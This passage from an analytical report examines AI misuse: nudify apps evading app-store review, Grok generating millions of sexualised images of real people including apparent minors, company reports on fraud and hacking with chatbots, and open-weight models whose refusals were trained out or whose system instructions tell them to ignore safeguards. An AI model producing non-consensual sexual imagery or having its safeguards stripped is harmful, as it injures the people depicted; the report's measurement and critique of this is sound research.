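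Apps that Apple and Google had deleted from their stores kept working on the phones the Tech Transparency Project had used for the October test. Removing a listing stops new downloads, but anyone who already has the app can keep making images until the developer's server shuts down or they delete the app.

### Stricter rules and their cost

Apple changed its guidelines three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the October report. The new text bans apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightens an existing ban on hidden features. Apple said it already prohibited such apps and removes developers who add these features after review.

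Sherman calls the change close to empty talk because the apps were already against the rules. Tsai (2026), a Mac software developer, argues in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* that Apple's reviewers cannot defend against an app that changes after approval and can only punish the deception afterwards. A clearer rule may help in disputes with developers who claim they didn't understand it, but developers who have built a server to deceive reviewers already understand the rule.

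Punishment afterwards usually means closing the developer's account, which removes all their apps from the store. Tsai quotes Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's App Review team and wrote many of its rules, on mistaken terminations, including one where the developer of an AI photo app received a termination notice that cited no app, date or screenshot. Shoemaker says that in his time a separate fraud team decided on terminations, and only for real fraud, but that since about mid-2026 reviewers have been issuing them without any apparent oversight.

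He relies on cases that reached him, so they don't show how often Apple makes this mistake. But losing an account is a disaster for a legitimate developer whose business, customers and reputation are tied to it, while an operator with dozens of accounts under different names loses only one of them. The penalty is therefore heaviest for the people who are easiest to reach, which is the objection Rupy raised against rules on lawful callers.

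It would help to know how many accounts the stores close and how many of the owners return. Neither company gave a yearly total of banned developer accounts in its replies to these investigations. A total would be hard to interpret without the reason for each ban, since stores also ban developers for payment fraud and fake reviews. The number of distinct people or companies behind the closed accounts would be more useful.

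The stores are well placed to work this out. They pay developers their share of sales, so they must have payment details even when the name or address on the listing is false. The person who collects the money may still be hiding behind a company, but two apps whose revenue goes to the same account are probably connected.

Ad reviewers and app reviewers could also work together better. In the hidden network, the explicit version seems to have appeared mainly to people who had clicked an advertisement, so neither Meta, which reviewed the advertisement, nor the stores, which reviewed the app, necessarily saw the whole sequence. An investigator who clicks the advertisement on an ordinary phone, installs the app and pays for an image would see what a customer sees. Nudify operators might respond by screening their customers, as online pharmacies did when brand owners made test purchases.

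### Tools that need no store

Even if app stores were stricter, people would have other ways to make these images. George Mason University surveyed 557 American teenagers, and more than half said they had used a nudification tool to make at least one image of themselves or someone else. More than a third said they had been victims. Chad Steel, the digital forensics researcher who led the survey, told Bloomberg that action by app stores and social media companies may have limited impact because many teenagers already know how to reach the tools through messaging apps or the tools' own websites.

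The first figure includes images that teenagers made of themselves, so it does not measure misuse. The second is much higher than the figures in other surveys. Mantzarlis cites a figure of 6 percent for American teenagers who have been targeted, and a Spanish survey in which one in five young people said they had been targeted before they were 18. Differences in wording, age and recruitment could explain some of the gap, as could growing use of these tools. The George Mason figures are therefore better evidence that teenagers are familiar with the tools than of exactly how many have been victims.

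Some teenagers who lose an app probably won't go straight to a website, so Steel's caveat is probably not decisive. A teenager who has to find a working site, create an account and pay for it may give up, particularly if the idea came from an Instagram advertisement. But someone determined to humiliate a classmate will probably find another tool, and the survey does not show how many teenagers are in each group.

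The websites are also vulnerable, because most of them rely on a few large hosting and sign-in companies. Chiu's lawsuit had shut down 11 of them by February 2026, "at least in California", so some may still be accessible elsewhere.

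## Misuse through large companies' own products

Around the start of 2026, xAI, a large developer, offered for free something close to what nudify apps sell. Users of X, Elon Musk's social network, could ask xAI's chatbot Grok to alter a stranger's photograph, and the result appeared publicly. Outsiders who collected those posts estimated that Grok made between 1.8 million and 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks. This episode is the strongest evidence against the view that most AI misuse comes from small operators.

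### How the images spread

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) reports the findings of an inquiry under Canada's privacy law. The inquiry found that people could reach Grok by tagging its account, @Grok, in a thread on X, by using a chat window inside X, or through Grok's own app and website. Images that @Grok made in a public thread were public by default. Images from the other routes stayed private unless the user shared a link.

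X users had been able to edit photographs through @Grok since about April 2025. In July xAI introduced a model that was better at keeping real people's faces recognisable. On 23 and 24 December X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the network, including other people's. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it, a 14-fold rise.

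The editing tool was about eight months old by then, so the technology alone does not explain the surge. Publicity from the network's owner, a simpler button and a ready audience probably contributed more. Nudify sellers, by contrast, have to pay for advertisements to reach an audience.

### Three estimates of the total

Three outside counts measured what @Grok posted on X, each in a different way.

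| | Genevieve Oh, deepfake researcher | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 24 hours, 5–6 January | 9 days from 31 December | 11 days from 29 December |
| What she or they counted | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" images | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Result | About 6,700 an hour | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million | About 3 million of 4.6 million |
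| Average per hour | 6,700 | 8,300 | 11,400 |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that researches and campaigns against online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, those figures give estimates of 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that appeared to show children.

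Each sampled image therefore represents about 231 images on X. Sampling error could put the estimate for children anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, but it could change the 3 million estimate by only about 1 percent. Classification errors could matter more, especially for age, which is hard to judge from a synthetic image.

The New York Times used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, and another to decide which were sexual. Reporters checked a selection by hand. They put the sexualised share at 41 percent at least and applied it to the full nine days. Conger and colleagues call the estimate conservative. The center's two extra days explain little of the gap between the estimates, since Grok posted only 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post. Most of it must come from the center's inclusion of men and children and from differences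 in what counted as sexual.

Oh's count of 6,700 sexualised images an hour, which Bloomberg published and The Star carried in *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X*, is harder to reconcile with the others. She found that 85 percent of Grok's images were sexualised, which implies a total of about 7,900 images an hour, while the Times's total works out at more than 20,000. It seems more likely that her data missed some posts, which would make her count too low, than that she measured a quiet day, because X's head of product said on 6 January that the network had just had its highest engagement ever.

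*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the research group AI Forensics, covers a separate sample of more than 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January. Of these images, 53 percent showed people in minimal attire. Google's Gemini model classified 2 percent of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger. That is four times the center's share for children, but it includes 18-year-olds and counts people regardless of how they were dressed.

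### The comparison with nudify sites

Oh also counted images on the five other leading websites for such content, which averaged 79 new "AI undressing images" an hour. In *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok*, the German technology site heise online read this as the total for all five, which would mean that Grok produced 85 times as many. Bloomberg's wording could also mean 79 per site, or 395 in all, in which case Grok produced 17 times as many.

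Both ratios compare a broad category with a narrow one. "Sexually suggestive" covers many pictures in which nobody is undressed. The center likewise counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's bikini picture of himself would probably qualify. Suppose only a tenth of Grok's images were of the kind that Oh counted on the five sites. On heise online's reading of the 79, the ratio would fall to about 8 to 1, and Grok would fall behind the sites if the fraction were below 1.2 percent. If the 79 is a figure for each site, the ratio would be less than 2 to 1, and Grok would fall behind if the fraction were below 6 percent.

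None of these counts shows whether the people pictured had consented, either. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not examine the original photographs or the requests, so it could not tell whether Grok had undressed a stranger, lightly edited a holiday picture or drawn a person who does not exist. Victims' complaints and public requests leave little doubt that a great many of the images were abusive, but nobody has shown what proportion were.

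The largest gap concerns private images. A nudify site normally gives the picture to the customer and does not post it, so a count of public images leaves out most of what these sites make. The 85 nudify websites that Mantzarlis and Lakatos studied might together earn up to $36 million a year. If each image cost $1, that would be 36 million images a year, or about 4,100 an hour, 52 times the 79 an hour that Oh counted. At $5 an image, it would still be 7.2 million a year, more than twice the center's estimate for Grok. The prices are guesses and the revenue is an upper estimate, but on these assumptions the small sites could make more images within a few months than Grok did in its 11-day burst.

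Grok also had private output. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that Grok's website and app could produce full nudity and sexual acts, far more explicit than what appeared on X. The public counts therefore leave out the worst of what both sides made.

Conger and colleagues also report that Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. At the average rate reported by the Times, Grok posted that many sexualised images in just over five hours. This compares only volume, and an explicit video usually does more harm than an image of someone in a swimsuit.

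Grok's public volume was probably far higher than any nudify site's during those days, even after generous corrections. The evidence does not extend to large developers in general. Other leading chatbots had stricter limits, and ChatGPT refused to put real people in sexualised clothing when Bloomberg tested it. One company that chose loose restrictions and had a social network could outproduce many small operators, but the balance might be quite different in a year when every large developer enforced strict limits.

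### What xAI and X changed

The companies say they began investigating on 28 December, the day the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls. Eleven days later, on 8 January, xAI blocked @Grok from making sexualised images of identifiable people and limited image generation through the account to paying subscribers.

AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* found that subscribers made 22 percent of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. It concludes that X "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". But the number of images fell sharply, and the share showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to under 10 percent by 13 and 14 January.

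On 14 January xAI announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing "such as bikinis", including for paying subscribers, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had extended its blocks to the app and website on the same day. Eight days later, however, Conger and colleagues reported that the app and website still let users make sexual content in private.

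Later changes were smaller. X issued stricter guidelines to its safety staff in January. By June, xAI had barred non-paying users from the image section of its app and website and said it had improved its detection of minors and of requests to remove clothing.

X told the commissioner in March that its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". The commissioner objected that the total number of violations was unclear, and that xAI had supplied no figures for its own app and website.

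### What still got through

Some of the images stayed online after the tool was changed. On 15 January, 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the center's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Some images remained available at their direct addresses after X removed the posts. One student told Bloomberg that she and her friends had reported altered pictures of her and received no answer. When she reported another post by one of the same users, X replied that it broke no rules.

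By late January, Grok mostly ignored requests on X to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Outside X, AI Forensics was still finding images on 19 January that Grok's image tool had made and that seemed to show minors. It passed the images to French authorities.

The problem continued after the winter. IBTimes UK published *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) in June. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, according to Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026) (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). Reuters found that Grok would make sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

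Grok had passed the Tech Transparency Project's April test, though the group's October list included it. These tests show that Grok's blocks sometimes fail, but they don't measure how often it still complies.

The counts also did not track where users went. Someone whom X turned away in January could have moved to Grok's app, a nudify site or a downloaded model. If many did, the fall on X overstates the overall fall in abuse. Some users probably gave up, particularly those who had joined in because other people would see the results.

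### How far regulators got

Regulators knew from the start which companies to pursue, so they met the first of the three tests of reach. They had more trouble with the other two, having authority over the companies and changing their conduct.

| Authority | Start | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK) | 12 January | Open; no provisional finding as of 14 October |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | 15 January | Found a breach on 11 June; matter unresolved |
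| European Commission | 26 January | Still open in early December |
| Amsterdam court | Suit by the Dutch group Offlimits | Preliminary ban on 26 March, backed by daily penalties |

Ofcom can investigate X, but it decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that British law limits what the regulator can do about standalone chatbots. Ofcom's case therefore covers the network where the milder images appeared but not the app and website that made the more explicit ones.

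Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make advertisers or payment providers withdraw. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records one change in conduct, X's immediate fix of a fault that let some accounts see pornography without passing an age check. Ofcom says the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints, and it was still gathering evidence.

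The European Commission's case concerns whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, as the Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle, who studied X's three annual risk reports, found that none of them assessed Grok and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites an account that puts Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, against an estimated 83.5 million monthly users late that year. X's €120 million fine in December 2025 was for other breaches of the Act, such as deceptive design, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*.

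The Canadian inquiry dealt most directly with who was responsible. X and xAI argued that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate, and that the user who typed the request, not the companies, was using the victim's personal information. The commissioner rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as a business. He also found that xAI, in its privacy assessment, had foreseen sexual exploitation by bad actors but not by large numbers of ordinary users, and had rated the occasional sexualised deepfake a low risk.

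The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend the image tool until they could prove their safeguards worked. They refused and instead agreed to annual outside audits and quarterly reports.

The Dutch court went further and banned generating or distributing images that undress people without their explicit permission, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court acted because it doubted that the companies' safeguards worked. The court also barred X from offering Grok on its network while people could use it to make illegal images. The penalty for defying the order is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

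The quickest results came before any of these authorities had ruled. xAI made its two main changes on 8 and 14 January, as governments in several countries demanded action. Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) calls the second a "rare win" for regulators, though public anger was also rising and may have mattered as much. By May, according to Figueiredo's *X's Grok deepfakes scandal has seen limber lawmaking eclipse regulatory response* (2026), lawmakers in Britain and the EU had hurried through new rules, but none of the investigations had finished. A large company with users, advertisers and investors to lose can respond to pressure in days, but it can also contest a formal case for most of a year, which few nudify sites could afford.

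### Fraud, hacking and influence operations

Outsiders could count Grok's images because they were public. Fraudsters, hackers and propagandists use chatbots in private, so most evidence about them comes from the companies that run the chatbots.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. They included covert influence campaigns, criminals writing malicious software, and scam operations that probably ran from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. A network may be one person with several accounts or an office with dozens of staff, so the number of offenders or closed accounts cannot be worked out from this figure.

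In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported that a single criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The same report covered North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American companies under false identities, and a seller of ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 targets and had succeeded in a few cases.

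Google's threat researchers reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of Gemini among government-backed hackers, and that Iranian operators accounted for about three quarters of its use by influence campaigns.

Of the offenders in these reports, the extortionist fits the description of a small, anonymous actor, while the state groups are large and well funded but no easier to arrest. All of them used the products of large companies, and those companies could close their accounts. Closing an account has a limited effect if the offender can open another or switch to a different company's model.

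### Why company reports cannot give a share

A company can report only the abuse it detects among its own users. It cannot calculate its share of AI-assisted fraud worldwide because it does not know how many frauds used a rival's chatbot or a model running on the fraudster's own computer.

Suppose 1,000 fraudsters use a large company's chatbot and 5,000 use downloaded models. If the company catches 800 and publishes their cases, and nobody detects any of the others, every published case involves that company, even though only 17 percent of the fraudsters use its chatbot. If a second chatbot company has another 1,000 fraudsters and never looks for them, it publishes nothing and appears to have no problem. Published cases therefore make companies that look for misuse seem worse than companies that don't bother and developers that can't see their users.

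Companies' findings also depend on whom they investigate. Google's study concentrated on government-backed groups and organised influence campaigns, so it could not measure how many petty criminals used Gemini. Companies also decide which cases to publish. They have reasons to choose dramatic cases that they stopped, which show vigilance, and to leave out cases that would embarrass them or help other offenders.

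Some company figures only compare different uses of the same product. OpenAI, for example, estimated in its October 2025 report that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to carry them out. This ratio doesn't show how many scams involve ChatGPT, and a single scammer may reach thousands of people.

In the Grok episode, the company's own count differed widely from an outsider's. X told the Canadian commissioner that, by 6 March, it had removed 126 posts containing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images after reports from users in Canada. Because that figure covers only one country and only posts that users reported, it is not an estimate of how much of this material Grok made. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a figure for its own app and website.

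## Open-weight models: use that no provider can see

Companies' reports on misuse cover only the models they run on their own servers. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer, no company receives the requests, so none can report them. Outsiders have to infer this use from the models people publish, the programs they build and the abusive material that turns up later.

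### What a download removes

A company that hosts its own model can log what people ask for, close the accounts of people who misuse it, and withdraw or correct the model for every user at once. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI cannot recall gpt-oss-120b in this way. People were downloading that open-weight model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

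The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases such models, notes that a correction only works if people choose to install it. Someone who wants to exploit a flaw has good reason to keep the old copy.

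Safeguards are also weaker once a model has been downloaded. Hosted services often check requests and answers with separate filters, which people running the model themselves can leave out. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but others can remove the refusals with further training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes technical protections for open-weight models as immature, because researchers have reversed several of them with very little extra training.

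How much a download hides depends on who runs the model afterwards.

| Where the model runs | Who can see the requests | Who can shut a user out | Who can correct the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | The developer | The developer, for everyone |
| An app whose operator runs a downloaded model | The operator | The operator | The operator, for that app |
| The user's own computer | Only the user | Nobody | The user, for that copy |

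An app's operator still depends on intermediaries, but a person who runs a model at home may need none of them after the download.

### Availability, intent and harm

Studies of open-weight models tend to provide one of three kinds of evidence. A model that anyone can download is evidence of availability. A description advertising it for making sexual pictures of a particular actress is evidence of intent, and such pictures of her online are evidence of harm. To attribute the harm to open-weight models, an investigator also needs to know which tool made the pictures, and that information is usually missing.

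*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) searched Hugging Face for text models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. It separated original altered models from republished copies, which are compressed versions that run on ordinary computers.

| | Original altered models | Republished copies |
|---|---|---|
| Number, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 | 8,164 |
| Accounts that published them | At least 1,055 | At least 1,011 |
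| Share of the largest accounts | 22 accounts: 31% | 3 accounts: 52% |

Among the producers of originals, 61 percent, or about 640 people, published only one model, and together they made less than a fifth of the originals. The 22 most active producers made about 49 each. 10a Labs also cites an earlier study of 8,608 altered models by Sokhansanj (2025), which found that the top 5 percent of producers had made 60 percent of them. Most of the models therefore come from the minority of producers who make several.

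Republishing models is even more concentrated than altering them. One account, which takes requests from the public, published 36 percent of all the copies. This is probably because altering models attracts many hobbyists with their own preferences, while compressing a finished model is routine work that an automated system can repeat for each new model with little extra effort.

There may be fewer than three groups, because one of the three leading accounts describes itself as part of the same team as the largest. Altered models make up only about 6 percent of that account's more than 26,000 models, so it looks more like a general conversion service than a business built on removing safeguards. For the other two accounts, the proportions are 80 and 74 percent, which suggests that their owners deliberately choose altered models or mostly receive requests for them.

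### Why deleting one original does little

Other people's accounts held roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 original models. If Hugging Face deleted the originals, anyone could still download the copies. If it deleted the copies too, other sites might still carry the models, and people who had already downloaded them could upload them again.

Deleting a model that has no public copies still removes it from public view, although private downloads remain. The average of 2.4 copies per original does not show how many originals have no copies. It also depends heavily on a few popular producers, and excluding one of them lowers it to about 1.9.

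10a Labs argues that action against the few big republishers would affect more of the supply than the same action against producers. The spam trade gives reason for some caution, because concentration mattered there only where suppliers were hard to replace, as banks were and web hosts were not. Republishers of altered models seem more like web hosts, since another account could run similar software on the same original models.

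There has been one chance to test this. After the researchers collected their data, one of the three leading accounts disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, about 11 percent of the total. 10a Labs says the models persist elsewhere but does not give a count. Someone could measure the displacement by searching for those 936 models and counting how many are still available.

Hugging Face may be a better point of control than any account on it, because one identifiable company hosts all the models in this study. But the study searched only Hugging Face, so its figures do not show how many altered models people share elsewhere or how easily producers could move to another host.

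By the study's percentages, roughly three quarters of the altered models and copies descend from models by four companies: Meta, Google, Mistral AI and Alibaba. More than a thousand small actors therefore depend on a few large companies, but only for the release of the original models. After that, the large companies have little influence over what the small actors do.

### What people build with altered models

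The same researchers found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that used, recommended or defaulted to an altered model. They classed 411 of them, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, meaning that the developers had designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or malicious software, and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. A security tester, for example, may have a lawful reason to want a model that does not refuse questions about attacks.

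The 25 percent is evidence of intent, but it is a share of published applications, not of users or crimes. GitHub users can star projects they like, and the 1,643 applications together had about 11,600 stars, an average of about seven each, so many may have hardly any users. Serious criminals have little reason to publish their code, so they would not appear in the count.

The labels are uncertain too. An AI model sorted every candidate once, and 10a Labs did not check a sample by hand or measure how often the model was wrong. The model discarded 30 percent of the Hugging Face search results as irrelevant, so the totals depend heavily on its classifications.

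The number of altered models is a poor measure of how many people use them. Producers published about 89 originals a month until late 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, because producing them had become easier. New applications began increasing before that surge, from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The researchers attribute this growth to easier installation. One family of altered models powers 30 percent of the applications, so removing hundreds of obscure models might affect fewer people than removing that family from the places where programs download it automatically.

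Some applications also bring altered models to people without technical skills. The researchers found 110 that mentioned Telegram, where a user can send messages to a bot. Each bot has an operator whose users can be counted and whose account Telegram can close.

### Image models built to depict real people

Unlike the altered text models, image models sometimes show who they might harm, because their makers name the person they are meant to depict. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 variants of open-weight image models with a celebrity label on one popular sharing site. Each variant adapts a general model to a particular subject. People had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since November 2022.

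The label covers more than film stars. More than a thousand variants had tags that linked their subjects to Instagram, and one depicted a woman with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Of the roughly 2,000 variants that the researchers labelled by hand, 96 percent depicted women. The researchers found no sign that any of the people depicted had consented.

As with the text models, a few people made a great many of the variants. Of 2,804 uploaders, 1,397 had shared only one, so about half of the uploaders accounted for about 4 percent of the variants. One person had uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning a small group of users could slow the supply.

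The uploaders' intent is harder to determine. About 15 percent of the variants were tagged "sexy", and fewer than half a percent had explicit tags. But the site prohibited suggestive depictions of real people, so uploaders who wanted to make such images had a reason to hide it. The researchers found descriptions that hinted at sexual use and many variants that depicted adult performers.

The study does not measure harm, and the 15 million downloads do not show how much occurred. Someone may have downloaded hundreds of variants without using any, or made thousands of images with just one. The researchers did not generate any images themselves, for ethical reasons, and the site receives no data on how people use the files on their own computers.

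The site's rules seemed to make a difference where it enforced them. It prohibited realistic models of minors and reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child abuse imagery. Hawkins and colleagues found no variants built to depict real-looking minors. Its rules on adults were less clear and did not explicitly prohibit models of real people made without their consent.

A developer's decision also changed what the small actors did. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released a new open-weight image model. By December, 44 percent of the model's variants that the researchers examined on the site depicted real people.

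### Self-hosted models that strangers can reach

People who run text models at home or on a rented server usually keep them private, but some leave them open to the internet by mistake or choice. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026) reports that researchers from the security companies SentinelOne and Censys found 175,108 computers exposed in this way, in 130 countries, over 293 days of scanning. All of them ran the same popular program for hosting models.

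The number of computers reachable at any one time was much smaller. More than a third appeared only once. A lasting group of about 23,000, or 13 percent, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for 76 percent of all sightings.

The researchers found at least 201 computers, about one in 900, with standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards. This is a minimum because they could read the instructions on only some of the machines. According to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026), instructions were visible for about a quarter of the models, and 7.5 percent of those could enable harmful activity. The share for all the models would therefore be between about 2 percent, if none of the hidden instructions were harmful, and about 77 percent, if all of them were. The true figure is probably much nearer the bottom of that range, but the data do not show this.

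A stranger may be using an exposed computer to write spam at its owner's expense. The owner, who may be a hobbyist or a company with poor security, would then be a victim, and easier to find than the offender. Even the owner can be hard to find, since between 16 and 19 percent of the computers had no clear network classification.

SentinelLABS describes what criminals could do with these machines, but its scans did not record crimes. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who leads research at SentinelOne, told Reuters that some use of this capacity was "obviously criminal", without giving a number. The OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-written summary, goes much further, claiming that hackers are exploiting thousands of the models for scams, disinformation and child abuse material. Counting that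 entry as an incident would mean treating possible crimes as recorded ones.

The scan also missed the people who matter most to the dispute, since a careful offender who runs a model on a laptop with no outside access would not appear among the 175,108. The study therefore measures carelessness better than misuse.

### Child abuse imagery and the tools behind it

Evidence of harm is strongest for child sexual abuse imagery, where trained analysts examine the material itself. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such imagery and gets it taken down, reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as realistic depictions of child sexual abuse. The charity's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a 14 percent increase over 2024.

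Although the total rose only modestly, the number of videos the analysts counted rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. If the two yearly totals are comparable, still images must have fallen from about 7,000 to about 4,600. The number of images then rose again. *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*, published in October 2026, reports that the charity found more in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, and *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the figures as 6,310 and 4,512.

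The fall of a third and the steep rise that followed may reflect changes in what offenders did or in where analysts searched. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says the charity's video total depends partly on where its staff look and what the public reports. The charity also cannot see material that people keep on their own devices or share over encrypted networks, so its counts are minimums and a poor guide to the trend.

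Analysts at the charity say that open-source tools, meaning models that anyone can download and change, remain the "tool of choice" for offenders. On one dark web forum in December 2025, they found 202 models for making this material. Offenders had trained some of them to reproduce the likenesses of identified victims. People on some forums warn one another against hosted services such as Grok because a company might identify them, and some forums ban users who try those services.

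This is the best evidence that offenders choose open-weight models because nobody can monitor their use. But it comes from forums whose members care a great deal about anonymity, and someone who makes an image with an ordinary app may never visit one. People also make harmful images of minors on hosted services, as the Grok episode showed. However, the estimates for Grok covered a much broader category than the charity's, which includes only images its analysts judge to depict abuse.

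Bengio and colleagues and Casper and colleagues both state that modified open-weight image models are the most common tools for making child abuse imagery. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Casper and colleagues cite the Internet Watch Foundation and the Oxford study of celebrity variants, but the Oxford researchers found no realistic models of minors on the site they searched. The claim seems to rest mostly on the experience of the foundation's analysts, who are in a good position to judge but have not published a breakdown of images by tool.

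Reports from victims have the opposite gap, since they can record harm without identifying the tool used. Report Remove, a service that helps children in Britain with sexual images of themselves, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed that someone had faked or altered the image. It received 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may have come from nudify apps, others from downloaded models or ordinary editing software.

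Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, calculated the computing power that past campaigns of disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and sexual extortion would need if AI produced the content. He found that consumer hardware could handle nearly all of them, using models small enough that legal thresholds based on computing power would miss them. This shows only that such misuse is feasible, and he notes that investigators rarely disclose which models real attackers used.

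| Source | Availability | Intent | Harm done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies | 411 applications classed as malicious | Not measured |
| Hawkins and colleagues | 34,439 variants that depict real people | Sexual tags and descriptions on some | Not measured |
| SentinelLABS | 175,108 reachable computers | At least 201 with safeguards switched off | Not measured |
| Puri | Simulated campaigns on consumer hardware | Not measured | Not measured |
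| Internet Watch Foundation | 202 models on one forum | Offenders built or shared them for abuse | 8,029 illegal items in 2025, made with various tools |
| CADE Project | Not measured | Not measured | 420 reports from children, tools unknown |

### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Even if investigators could trace every abusive image to the tool that made it, they would still have to ask what the offender would have done without that tool. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues raised this objection in 2024, arguing that critics of open-weight models should measure marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and other existing tools.

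Suppose 1,000 people use a downloaded model to make sexual images of acquaintances. Without the model, 700 of them would have used a nudify site, 100 would have edited photographs by hand and 200 would have given up. The model is involved in all 1,000 cases, but only 200 of them would not have happened without it. If nearly all the users would have found another tool, we could learn almost nothing about added harm from counts of downloads and altered models.

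The objection is valid within limits, and none of the studies above resolves it. They count tools or victims, and none tracked what offenders did when a tool was unavailable. The 800 people who would have found another route are the displacement, and nobody has measured displacement for nudify apps either.

However, the alternatives in this comparison are often open-weight models too. Many nudify sites need an image model, and a small operator can download one more easily than train one. Puri notes that the original DeepNude app used a lightweight model, and the Tennessee plaintiffs allege that the app in their case relied on Stability AI's tools. If the 700 people would have moved to sites that run on downloaded models, those models as a group are responsible for many more than 200 cases.

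Whether that matters depends on the decision at hand. A developer about to release a new image model should compare it with everything already available, including older open-weight models that nobody can withdraw. By that standard, the new model may add little. Someone who wants to know how much of today's misuse comes from open-weight models should instead compare today with a world in which none had been released, and the answer could be far higher.

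Tse and colleagues accept marginal risk as a useful test but list problems with how people apply it. Most evaluations do not compare models systematically with existing tools. A comparison on the day of release also misses later modifications to the model, so they recommend testing versions with the safeguards removed. Small increases can also add up. If ten releases in a row each make a harm 5 percent more common, it ends up 63 percent more common.

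The marginal risk of an open-weight model also depends on what other tools are available. When a hosted service tightens its limits, as xAI did with Grok, it removes an alternative, so the same downloadable model adds more harm. Open-weight models add less harm when hosted services are careless.

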